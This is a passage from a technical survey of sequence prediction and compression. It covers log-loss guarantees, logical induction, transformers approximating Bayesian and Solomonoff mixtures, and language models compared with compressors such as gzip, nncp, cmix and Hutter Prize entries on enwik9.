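### From tests to log loss

If the tests are strong enough, indistinguishability also limits regret. Let Q be an alternative to the predictor P, and consider a test that outputs the number log(Q(y)/P(y)) instead of accepting or rejecting. When the symbol y is drawn from P, the average output is minus a KL divergence, so it is at most zero. If the average on real symbols is at most ε higher, P's regret against Q is at most ε bits per symbol. This is still much weaker than dominance, because an ε of 0.001 allows a million bits of regret over a billion symbols.

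Conversely, low regret against the true source always implies indistinguishability. If the regret averages δ nats per symbol, a test that looks at k symbols at a time has an advantage of at most √(kδ/2), according to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. With δ = 0.0001 and k = 10, this is 0.022. By the same paper's main theorem, minimising log loss one token at a time can make a model pass tests on longer stretches of text, even if its regret is large and nobody knows the tests.

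The models are *recurrent networks*, which carry the values of some of their units from one step to the next. A test receives a real text up to some position, followed by either the next k real tokens or k tokens generated by the model. The proof starts from a test that accepts the model's continuations more often than real ones, with an advantage of α. Multiplying the probability of each accepted continuation by e^−α and rescaling lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. Continuations from neighbouring positions overlap, so the correction applies only at every k-th position. The hybrid argument turned a test for randomness into a next-bit predictor in a similar way.

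A somewhat larger network can contain both the old network and the test, so it can make this correction itself. So if the best network of some size fails a test by more than ε, the best network of the next size has a loss at least ε²/(4k) lower. For binary tokens, the loss starts at ln 2 nats and can't fall below zero, so such failures can occur at no more than 4k·ln 2/ε² sizes, or about 2,800 when k = 10 and ε = 0.1. If a size is chosen at random from a list of ten times as many sizes, the best network of that size passes every test with probability at least 0.9.

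The required number of units is proportional to (k²/ε⁴)·(ℓ + k), where ℓ is the number of units in the tests, which are also recurrent networks. It doesn't depend on the length of the text. For ℓ = 1,000, it is about a billion, up to a constant factor. The running time is far worse. For binary tokens, each correction sums over all 2^k continuations, and each sum has to run the previous network. The resulting bound multiplies the tests' running time by k·2^k raised to a power proportional to k/ε². Even if the hidden constant were 1, this factor would be more than 10^4,000 in the example.

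The theorem proves little about training in practice. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss over all networks of a given size and running time, but gradient descent may stop far above that minimum, and presumably would on noisy parities. This loss is the expected loss on the true distribution, and the paper does not bound how much training text is needed. The proof also relies on units that can multiply and divide, and it does not cover transformers.

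### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) aims for a guarantee against all polynomial-time strategies at once. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the billionth digit of π is a 7", and revises them every day as a slow process proves more theorems. Each probability acts as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and traders can buy and sell shares at that price. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

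If certain digits of π are too hard to compute in time and show no pattern that such traders could use, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Although each statement is either true or false, a price that matches the frequency of 7s is enough to prevent these traders from exploiting it, just as predicting ½ is enough for pseudorandom labels.

Each day the algorithm combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader, then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. This requirement matters for a statement that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents, which works like Putnam's construction. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. But when a trader buys at low prices,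 sells at high ones, and changes its orders continuously, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

The prices are computable, but the algorithm may run much longer than the traders that cannot exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical and leave its running time unspecified. They also prove that no computable function gives the time each provable statement's price will take to come within a given distance of $1. With such a function, one could wait that long and conclude that any statement still priced lower has no proof. Together with a search for proofs, this would decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do.

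### Testing a trained network

Of these guarantees, only indistinguishability for a fixed list of tests can be checked directly on a trained network. For a million tests chosen in advance, about 400,000 independent real examples and as many simulated ones are enough to estimate every test's advantage to within 0.01, with 99 percent confidence.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applies one such test to language models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It compares a model's log loss on human text with its log loss on text it generates. The two would be equal if the generated text were indistinguishable from human text. For models without instruction tuning, the loss on generated text was higher, and the gap widened with length in texts of up to 1,024 tokens. On two datasets of ordinary text, the gap shrank roughly as the model's size to the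 power −0.05, so a model ten times as large would reduce it by about 11 percent. On computer code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap. Instruction tuning raised the loss on human text and lowered the loss on generated text, which in the largest models fell below the loss on human text.

Researchers can also search for a test by training a classifier. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports that classifiers could tell generated images from real ones in every setting tested, until the images were reduced to representations that had lost most of their information. A classifier that succeeds on new data proves that the generator fails, but one that does no better than chance proves much less, because another classifier might succeed. On cipher output, for example, the only successful test may be one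 that contains the key.

The theorem about next-token loss suggests an indirect check by training a slightly larger network and seeing whether the loss falls by ε²/(4k). With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.00025 nats per token, which is measurable on enough text. But if the loss doesn't fall, training may have missed the minimum at the larger size. Logical induction offers no such check, because exploitation requires unlimited gains, which no finite record of prices can establish or rule out.

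## Neural networks trained on sources whose best predictor is known

Researchers who generate the data themselves can measure how far a network is from the best possible predictor. They give each source in a class a weight, pick a source at random according to the weights and draw a sequence from it. They repeat this many times and train one network to predict all the sequences. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, so it can adapt to a new source only by using the earlier symbols of the same sequence, an ability known as *in-context learning*. The researchers compare the network's log loss on new sequences with that of the Bayesian mixture over the same sources.

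### Why training aims at the mixture

Let Q₁, Q₂, … be the sources and w₁, w₂, … their weights, which add up to 1. The procedure produces a string x with probability w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …, which is the mixture probability P(x). The training sequences are therefore samples from the mixture. If the network gives x the probability R(x), its expected log loss is

E[−log R(x)] = E[−log P(x)] + E[log(P(x)/R(x))],

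where E is the average under P. The first term is the mixture's own loss, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from P to R, which is zero only if R equals P. The mixture is therefore the only predictor with the lowest possible expected loss.

For example, suppose half the sequences come from a coin with bias 0.2 and half from one with bias 0.8. Of the sequences that begin with a 1, four fifths come from the second coin, so the best estimate of the chance of another 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, although neither coin has that bias. After ten 1s, the best estimate is just under 0.8. If the biases were uniformly distributed instead, the best predictor would be Laplace's rule, which gives 0.92 after ten 1s.

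In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on each of these two priors and tested both on the coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the loss of the transformer trained on just those two coins was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. For the two exact mixtures, the difference was 2.290 bits.

### Learning Universal Predictors

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this method to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They compared transformers with several types of recurrent network, including *LSTMs*, which have units designed to preserve information over many steps, and networks with an added stack or tape. Each type came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols from one of three kinds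 of data.

| Data | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Tree sources | the exact mixture |
| 15 formal-language tasks | a predictor that knows the task |
| Random programs | an upper bound on the mixture's loss |

Grau-Moya and colleagues drew the tree sources from the prior that context-tree weighting uses, with a maximum depth of 24, so context-tree weighting computes the exact mixture over these sources. On 6,000 test sequences, the largest transformer matched the average regret of context-tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close.

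This average gives little weight to long contexts. Half the trees never split, so their sequences are plain coin tosses, and only about one prediction in 2,000 depends on 11 or more preceding bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider their results for such long contexts less reliable and report that the networks had the most difficulty with medium-length contexts.

The formal-language tasks include checking parity, reversing strings, adding binary numbers and sorting. Each network learned all 15 tasks together and was scored only on its predictions of the answers. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin. Regret here is relative to a predictor that already knows the task, so even the exact mixture would have some regret until the examples identified the task.

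The third kind of data came from random programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The mixture over these programs is a version of the time-bounded universal distribution Q_t. It is easy to sample from, but its probabilities are hard to compute, so there is no exact benchmark for this data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues use an upper bound instead. Each instruction has probability 1/7, so a program of ℓ instructions adds 7^−ℓ to the probability of its output. The mixture therefore loses at most 2.81ℓ bits on that output. To tighten the bound, they delete many of the generating program's instructions that had no effect on the output. If 20 instructions remain, the bound is 56 bits, whereas uniform guessing would lose 1,046 bits on 256 symbols.

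Every network had a lower average loss than this bound without seeing the programs. But the mixture's loss could be far below the bound, because many programs print the same output, so this result doesn't show that the networks came close to the mixture. The data were also easy to predict, since only about 1 in 5,000 sampled programs printed anything irregular. The team later found a way to sample interesting programs 137 times as often, but had not yet retrained the networks on their output.

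The paper proves that training on such data converges to Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs grow, if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic. If one-way functions exist, the assumptions must fail at some point, because no efficient method can produce a predictor that matches Q_t as the limits grow.

### Transformers on Markov sources

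In a *Markov source* of order k, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that two-layer transformers trained on random sources of order 1 end up close to the mixture's loss. Their loss drops early in training, barely improves for a long time, and then drops rapidly again to near the optimum. The paper attributes part of the delay to a simpler strategy that counts symbols and ignores context. Anyone who measured the gap to the optimum during the plateau would therefore underestimate what the network can learn.

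The network also needs enough varied data. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) tested transformers on sources that did not occur in training. The transformers estimated the probabilities from the current sequence, rather than memorising training patterns, only when the network and the training set each exceeded a threshold size.

The best predictor also depends on how the sources are drawn. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares two priors for sources of order k. Under one, the probabilities in different contexts are independent, and the best predictor adds a constant to the counts in the current context. Under the other, contexts that end in the same symbols have similar probabilities, so counts from one context also help prediction in related ones.

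Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026) note in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* that tree sources are harder because the predictor must also learn which contexts matter. Single-layer transformers failed at this in their experiments. An earlier version of their work, *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (2024), describes a transformer with D + 2 layers that closely imitates context-tree weighting for trees of depth D. This construction would use 26 layers for trees of depth 24, whereas the largest transformer of Grau-Moya and colleagues matched the average regret with six. The construction may use more layers than necessary, or the match may depend on how rarely long contexts matter in Grau-Moya and colleagues' data.

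Feder and Urbanke tested whether transformers can find a hidden structure that all contexts share. In one of their sources, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of coordinates, one with two possible values and one with eight, and each coordinate follows its own Markov source of order 1. The assignment of symbols to pairs is secret and changes from sequence to sequence. The exact mixture sums over all possible assignments, of which there are about 260 million if equivalent ones are counted once. The table below shows the regret for the next symbol after 1,024 symbols, relative to a predictor that knows the source.

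| Predictor | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture | 0.038 |
| Mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |
| Eight-layer transformers, trained longer | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The two-layer transformers showed no sign of using the pairs, while the eight-layer ones came within about 0.002 bits of the exact mixture. The largest network had 26 million parameters, so the results do not cover networks the size of current language models. Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss does not prove that a network performs the mixture's calculations internally.

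### How much a small gap guarantees

The exact mixture P has a regret of at most log(1/w) bits against every source of weight w. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of this guarantee holds for a network that only approximates the mixture. They assume that the network's expected total loss on a sequence drawn from the training distribution exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. This means that the KL divergence from P to the network's distribution R is at most η.

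The guarantee survives on average. If one weights the sources as in training, the average of the network's excess loss over the mixture is exactly the KL divergence, so it is at most η. For an individual source Q of weight w, Li and Teng prove a much weaker bound,

expected regret ≤ 1.58·(log(1/w) + η/w).

They used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked and revised. A bound of the same form, with slightly different constants, has a short proof. Let r(x) = R(x)/P(x), and measure η in nats for now.

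1. The number r − 1 − ln r is never negative. If x is drawn from P, the average of r is at most 1 and the average of −ln r is at most η, so the average of r − 1 − ln r is at most η.
2. Since the mixture dominates Q, Q(x) is at most P(x)/w. The average of r − 1 − ln r for x drawn from Q is therefore at most η/w.
3. The average of r under Q cannot be negative, so the average of −ln r under Q is at most η/w + 1. This average is the network's expected excess loss over the mixture on Q.

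In bits, the excess is at most η/w + 1.44. Adding the mixture's own regret gives a total of at most log(1/w) + η/w + 1.44.

The term η/w can be very large, and Li and Teng show that it is unavoidable. They change the network's predictions only after an opening string that is rare in training but certain under one source. Suppose there are 2^20 equally weighted sources, each printing its own 20-bit string and then only 0s. The mixture loses 20 bits on the first 20 symbols and nothing afterwards. The network agrees with the mixture except after one 20-bit string, where it gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each for the next 10,000 symbols.

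The network's loss on the source with that string is 10,000 bits higher than the mixture's. About one training sequence in a million comes from this source, so η is 10,000/2^20, or less than 0.01 bits for a whole sequence of more than 10,000 symbols. The short proof bounds the excess at 10,001.44 bits, which is nearly exact here. A test on 6,000 random sequences, as many as Grau-Moya and colleagues used, would have less than a 1 percent chance of including a sequence from this source.

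The problem is worse for Solomonoff's predictor because a source with a K-bit program has a weight of only about 2^−K. For K = 100, even an η of a billionth of a bit allows an excess of about 10^21 bits. Li and Teng prove that, up to a constant factor, the worst network with a given η has such an excess on infinitely many sources. The network also lacks the guarantee that holds for every string, since R(x) can be far smaller than P(x) on strings that rarely occur in training.

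Training more often on important sources reduces the problem. Suppose a family of sources makes up a millionth of the training data and η is 0.01. Li and Teng's theorem limits the average excess on this family, compared with a mixture over the family alone, to about 15,900 bits. If the family made up a tenth of the data and η stayed the same, the limit would fall to 5.4 bits.

Limited training data cause a further error. Li and Teng prove that this part of the expected squared error in the probabilities shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 256-bit string is possible, that probability is at most 2^−256, so the bound is useless until there are around 2^512 training sequences.

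### Sources outside the training data

A small gap shows that a network is close to one chosen mixture on data like the training data. It doesn't guarantee anything about other sources, because the bound with η/w applies only to sources that have positive weight in the mixture.

In one experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols that stood for pairs of coordinates according to a fixed table, then shuffled which symbol stood for which pair in the test sequences. The exact mixture still uses the old table, so it can never learn the new source. For one setting, they calculated that its regret would approach 2.24 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the mixture's regret was 2.30 bits per symbol and the transformer's was 2.31. The transformer continued to match the mixture on an unfamiliar source, but both predicted badly. A predictor that estimated the probabilities separately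 for each preceding symbol would eventually learn the source.

A network that matches the best predictor at its training length can fail to do so on longer sequences from the same sources. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended their test sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly beyond the training length, while the LSTMs handled the longer sequences best. Context-tree weighting has no such limit. Training on program outputs gave transformers only a small gain in accuracy on the formal-language tasks.

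Context-tree weighting fails on simple sequences such as the binary integers written one after another, and even a network that matched it at every length would fail on them too.

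## Language models against general-purpose compressors

Nobody knows the true source of an encyclopedia, a photograph or a recording, so researchers have no exact mixture to compare a network with. They can still compare the network with other compressors on the same file.

Language models predict text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and arithmetic coding uses these predictions to compress the text. Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses can be compared per byte of the original text but not per token. If a model gives probability 1/8 to a four-byte token, encoding it takes 3 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte. An uncompressed file uses 8 bits per byte, so an average of 0.8 bits per byte shrinks it to a tenth of its size.

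The decoder needs both the compressed file and the model to recover the text. *Raw* compression rates leave out the model's size, while *size-adjusted* rates add it to the size of the compressed file, as a two-part code does.

### Adding the weights

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports both rates. One of its test files is *enwik9*, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, including its markup. The table compares gzip, a standard compressor, with a small transformer and Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes.

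| | Compressed text | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89 MB | 14,000 MB | 14,089 MB |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 170 MB | 7 MB | 177 MB |
| gzip | 323 MB | none | 323 MB |

Llama 2 has the best raw compression rate but the worst rate when model size is counted. Its compressed output and weights together take up 44 times as much space as the gzip file and 14 times as much as the original data.

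The weights need to be stored only once, however much text is compressed, so the ranking of compressors depends on the size of the file. Llama 2 saves 0.234 bytes per byte of text compared with gzip, which makes up for its 14 GB of weights after about 60 GB of similar text. Larger models need far more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, compresses enwik9 to 83 MB, only 6 MB less than Llama 2, but its weights take up 126 GB more. It would have to compress about 21 TB of text to match Llama 2's total size, including weights.

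### Text models on images and audio

Delétang and colleagues also tested three other datasets of one gigabyte each: greyscale patches of photographs from ImageNet, speech from the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, and random bytes. They cut all the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes, and the language models compressed each chunk without access to earlier ones. Llama 2 and Chinchilla had been trained mainly on text, and the small transformer only on *enwik8*, the first tenth of enwik9.

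The baselines were gzip and LZMA2, which use Lempel and Ziv's method of copying repeated strings, and two specialised formats, PNG for images and FLAC for audio. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size. Adding the last column to any other column gives the size-adjusted rate.

| | Text | Images | Audio | Random | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 0 |
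| gzip, chunks | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 | 0 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 0 |
| LZMA2, chunks | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 | 100.0 | 0 |
| PNG, whole file | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 0 |
| FLAC, chunks | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 | 0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 0.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 | 200 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,400 |
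| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,000 |

The largest Chinchilla model has the lowest raw rate on text, images and audio. The paper's abstract reports lower rates for images (43.4 percent) and audio (16.4 percent) than the results table does. Since the model was trained on text, it must have adapted to the images and audio from the earlier bytes of each chunk.

The paper emphasises that a text model beat PNG on images and FLAC on audio. Both were weak baselines here, because LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, also beat them when it could use the whole file. The largest model still has a substantial lead over LZMA2, about 10 percentage points on images and 9 on audio, but only if its 140 GB of weights are left out of the compressed size. The smallest Chinchilla model compressed images less well than PNG or whole-file LZMA2.

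*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) repeats the experiment with Qwen3, a newer family of language models. Other recent work has tried to get the benefits of a large network without storing its weights.

### Learning while compressing

A network can also learn from the file it is compressing. The encoder and the decoder start with identical untrained networks. The encoder trains its network on each batch of tokens after encoding it, and the decoder does the same after recovering the batch. The compressed file therefore needs to include the training program but not the trained weights.

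Fabrice Bellard's compressor nncp works this way. Version 3 uses a transformer with 199 million parameters, according to Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs by how far they compress enwik9. At two bytes each, the trained weights would take 398 MB, more than gzip's entire output for enwik9. But version 3.2 compresses enwik9 to 107.26 MB, including the program. The compressed file omits the weights but needs extra bits for the early text, which the network predicts poorly because it hasn't learned much yet.

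Decoding is as slow as encoding, because the decoder has to repeat all of the training. It must also reproduce every calculation exactly, since a rounding difference could change a probability and corrupt everything decoded after that point.

*tufazip* (He, 2026) combines both approaches. He first trained a transformer with 34 million parameters and rounded its weights to fit in 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. The program copies the transformer's two layers to fill the twelve layers of a network with 163 million parameters, which continues to learn during compression. The total is 105.39 MB, compared with 105.98 MB for a version that started from an untrained network, so the stored weights save slightly more space than they take up. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 68 MB and the total would be about 169 MB.

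He also tried a larger starting model with six layers. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports that this model reduced the compressed text to 99.17 MB, but that including its weights made the total larger than for the version with no stored weights.

Another program in the same article, DNA-4, reaches 105.55 MB. On one consumer graphics card, it takes 19.8 hours to compress the file, including training, and 2.6 hours to decompress it. The difference suggests that its decoder receives trained weights instead of training again. Tufazip saves 0.16 MB more but takes 7.5 days to decompress the file on two data-centre processors.

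### The text compression contests

Mahoney's benchmark counts the size of the decompression program in its ranking, but not running time or memory. In March 2026 nncp was first. The first version of He's tufazip was second when he submitted it in early September. By the benchmark's 19 November update, the improved version was thirteenth. According to Tufa Labs, where He works, all twelve programs above it combine a transformer with hand-built predictors. One of them, cmix-neif 2.0, compresses the file to 89.35 MB.

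The figures below come from Mahoney's March table and, for cmix-neif and tufazip, from Tom's Hardware. The times were measured on different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| | Total size | Bits per byte | Time to decompress |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 MB | 0.71 | 49 hours |
| tufazip | 105.39 MB | 0.84 | 7.5 days |
| nncp 3.2 | 107.26 MB | 0.86 | 66 hours |
| cmix 21 | 108.24 MB | 0.87 | 7.4 days |
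| xz | 197.37 MB | 1.58 | 20 seconds |
| Context-tree weighting | 212.04 MB | 1.70 | 5.4 hours |
| bzip2 | 254.01 MB | 2.03 | 2 minutes |
| gzip | 322.63 MB | 2.58 | 17 seconds |

Context-tree weighting has much better guarantees than Lempel–Ziv coding, but it compresses encyclopedia text less than xz, which uses the Lempel–Ziv variant LZMA2. Memory may explain part of this, since the context-tree program used 144 MB and xz used 6 GB. Encyclopedia text also contains many long repeated phrases, which xz can copy from anywhere in the file.

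The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter funds, uses the same file but limits programs to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and doesn't allow a graphics processor. The time limit in hours is 70,000 divided by the computer's score on a standard speed test, which gives about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' test laptop. In June 2026 the record listed on the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, was 110,793,128 bytes, which *fx2-cmix* by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll had reached in September 2024. To win money, a new entry had to be below 109,685,197 bytes. The later submission *cmix-obias* builds on *fx2-cmix* and adds 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance.

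### Mixing many small predictors

The cmix programs predict one bit at a time by combining many small predictors. Most of these track what followed a particular context, such as the last few letters or the previous word, earlier in the file. fx-cmix, the prize winner before fx2-cmix, has 30 main predictors, some of which use the current link, table column, list or quotation as context. Since 2016, cmix has also included a recurrent network that learns during compression.

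These programs combine the probabilities by a method that Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, calls logistic mixing, rather than averaging them as a Bayesian mixture does. The method converts each probability p to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p), adds up these logarithms with adjustable weights, and converts the sum back to a probability. After each bit, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

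Suppose two predictors each give a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1, or odds of 9 to 1. A Bayesian mixture also gives 0.9, whatever its weights. Logistic mixing with both weights equal to 1 multiplies the odds to get 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. This is appropriate if the predictors rely on independent evidence. If they always make the same predictions from the same evidence, 0.988 is overconfident, and the resulting losses lower the weights towards ½ each, which gives 0.9 again.

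A good mixer can therefore predict much better than any of its components. The components run quickly because each only looks up and updates a few numbers per bit. But people chose the contexts by hand, often for this particular file, so the components do not cover a general class such as all short programs.

### From beating gzip to near-universal prediction

Beating gzip on text, images and audio is weak evidence that a language model is close to a universal predictor, because gzip can copy only from the last 32 kB and compresses enwik9 to more than three times the size that cmix-neif does. A predictor can also beat gzip on one kind of data and fail on others. The transformer with 3.2 million parameters compresses Wikipedia far better than gzip does, but it more than doubles the size of images, recordings and random data.

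The random data provide a simple test, because any broad class of sources includes fair coin tosses. A predictor that gives each bit a probability of ½ leaves the file at 100 percent of its original size. The largest Chinchilla model is close, at 100.8 percent, an excess of about 131 bits per chunk. The small transformer's excess is about 2,500 bytes per chunk, more than the chunk itself. Mixing either model with the uniform predictor, at equal weights, would reduce the excess to at most 1 bit per chunk and add at most 1 bit per chunk on other data. This would improve the small transformer's rates on images and audio to about 100 percent, but wouldn't help the model learn their structure.

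Short chunks also make universality hard to measure. Solomonoff's predictor may lose K bits before it has learned a source with a K-bit program. For K = 10,000 this is 1,250 bytes, which is negligible in a gigabyte but 61 percent of a 2,048-byte chunk. The predictor would also have to start again in every chunk. A test on short chunks therefore mostly measures a model's prior knowledge and how quickly it adapts, and can't show whether the model would learn an unfamiliar source from more data.

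On enwik9, cmix-neif is a stronger baseline. Its total of 89.35 MB, including the program, is about the same as Llama 2's 89 MB, which excludes 14 GB of weights. Llama 2 had been trained on a great deal of other text but could use at most 2,048 bytes of the file at a time, while cmix-neif could learn from everything it had already compressed. A language model that predicts English well can still leave much of the structure in a particular file unused.

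The smallest known compressed size of a file is only an upper bound on its information content. The shortest program that prints enwik9 might be much shorter than any contest entry, and no general method can find its length. Between March and November 2026, the smallest known total fell by at least 17.9 MB, so the March record had overstated the file's information content by at least that much. No compressor in the study shrank the random data, and presumably none would shrink pseudorandom bytes either, even though short programs can generate them.

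### Training text, windows and tokens

Raw rates can also be too favourable to a pre-trained model. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage on enwik9 may come from memorised text. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that its training data contained the images or recordings in text form. Size-adjusted rates avoid this problem because they include the size of the weights, which hold any memorised text. A program that learns only from the file it compresses has no earlier training text to memorise.

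The 2,048-byte limit hurts every method, but some more than others. It roughly doubles LZMA2's output on enwik9, from 23.0 to 50.0 percent of the original size, and increases gzip's by half. Language models would presumably benefit from a longer window too, but the experiment did not measure this. Delétang and colleagues used separate chunks because moving the window one byte at a time would have taken much longer.

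Vocabulary size had opposite effects on small and larger models. In a separate test, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers on enwik8 with vocabularies ranging from single characters to 20,000 tokens, then measured their raw rates on enwik9. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so more text fits into the window, but each token is harder to predict. The largest vocabulary improved the rate of a model with 200,000 parameters from 22.9 to 19.3 percent and worsened that of a model with 38 million from 6.4 to 9.0 percent. A vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens has also outperformed ones of 8,000 and 16,000.

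The figure of 6.4 percent is suspiciously low. The model was trained on a tenth of the file. Even if it encoded that tenth in zero bits, it must have compressed the rest to 7.1 percent of its original size. That is better than the result from the largest Chinchilla model, which has more than 1,800 times as many parameters, so the figure needs an independent check.

### Compression as a measure of capability

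Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. A program that knew the correct probability of every human conversation could work out how likely each possible reply was and choose one as a person would. Knowledge of spelling, grammar and facts also improves compression, because it makes the next word easier to predict. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) later found that the better language models compressed text from outside their training data, the higher their average scores on other benchmarks.

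The correlation may partly reflect a common cause, because more parameters and more training data improve both results. It can also break down when training changes. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which makes models more useful as assistants, raised their loss on human text. Average loss also gives little weight to rare abilities. Needing 10 extra bits on one difficult step of a proof adds only 0.0001 bits per byte to a model's loss on 100,000 bytes of text.

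Scores on one fixed file are even weaker evidence. The Hutter Prize allows programs tuned to enwik9 that fail on every other input. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, points out that nobody knows whether the winning programs have learned grammar, meaning or only formatting, and suspects that the recent ones overfit the file. Results from cmix support this suspicion. Version 19 adopted changes from two prize entries, one of which reorders the articles, and reduced the compressed size of enwik9 by 4.2 MB, or 3.7 percent, but saved only 345 bytes on enwik8. If it had become better at predicting English in general, it should have saved more on enwik8.

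Hidden test data reduce this problem. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* uses hidden test data and four large outside datasets, and reports that several entries matched or beat established compressors on the outside datasets.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* objects instead that counting the decompressor's size excludes large pre-trained models, where most progress in AI now happens. A model with an extra terabyte of weights that saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress 800 TB of text before the savings offset the weights. The objection applies less to networks that learn during compression, since their trained weights do not count toward the decompressor's size. But these networks must repeat the training for every decompression, so running time limits their size instead.

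The essay proposes a contest in which models predict future changes to Wikipedia, which they cannot have memorised, with a limit on computation instead of size. Every entrant would see the current champion's predictions and score only for the bits it saved beyond them. This would measure how much each new model adds to the best existing one, but it still wouldn't measure how far the best existing model is from the best possible predictor.
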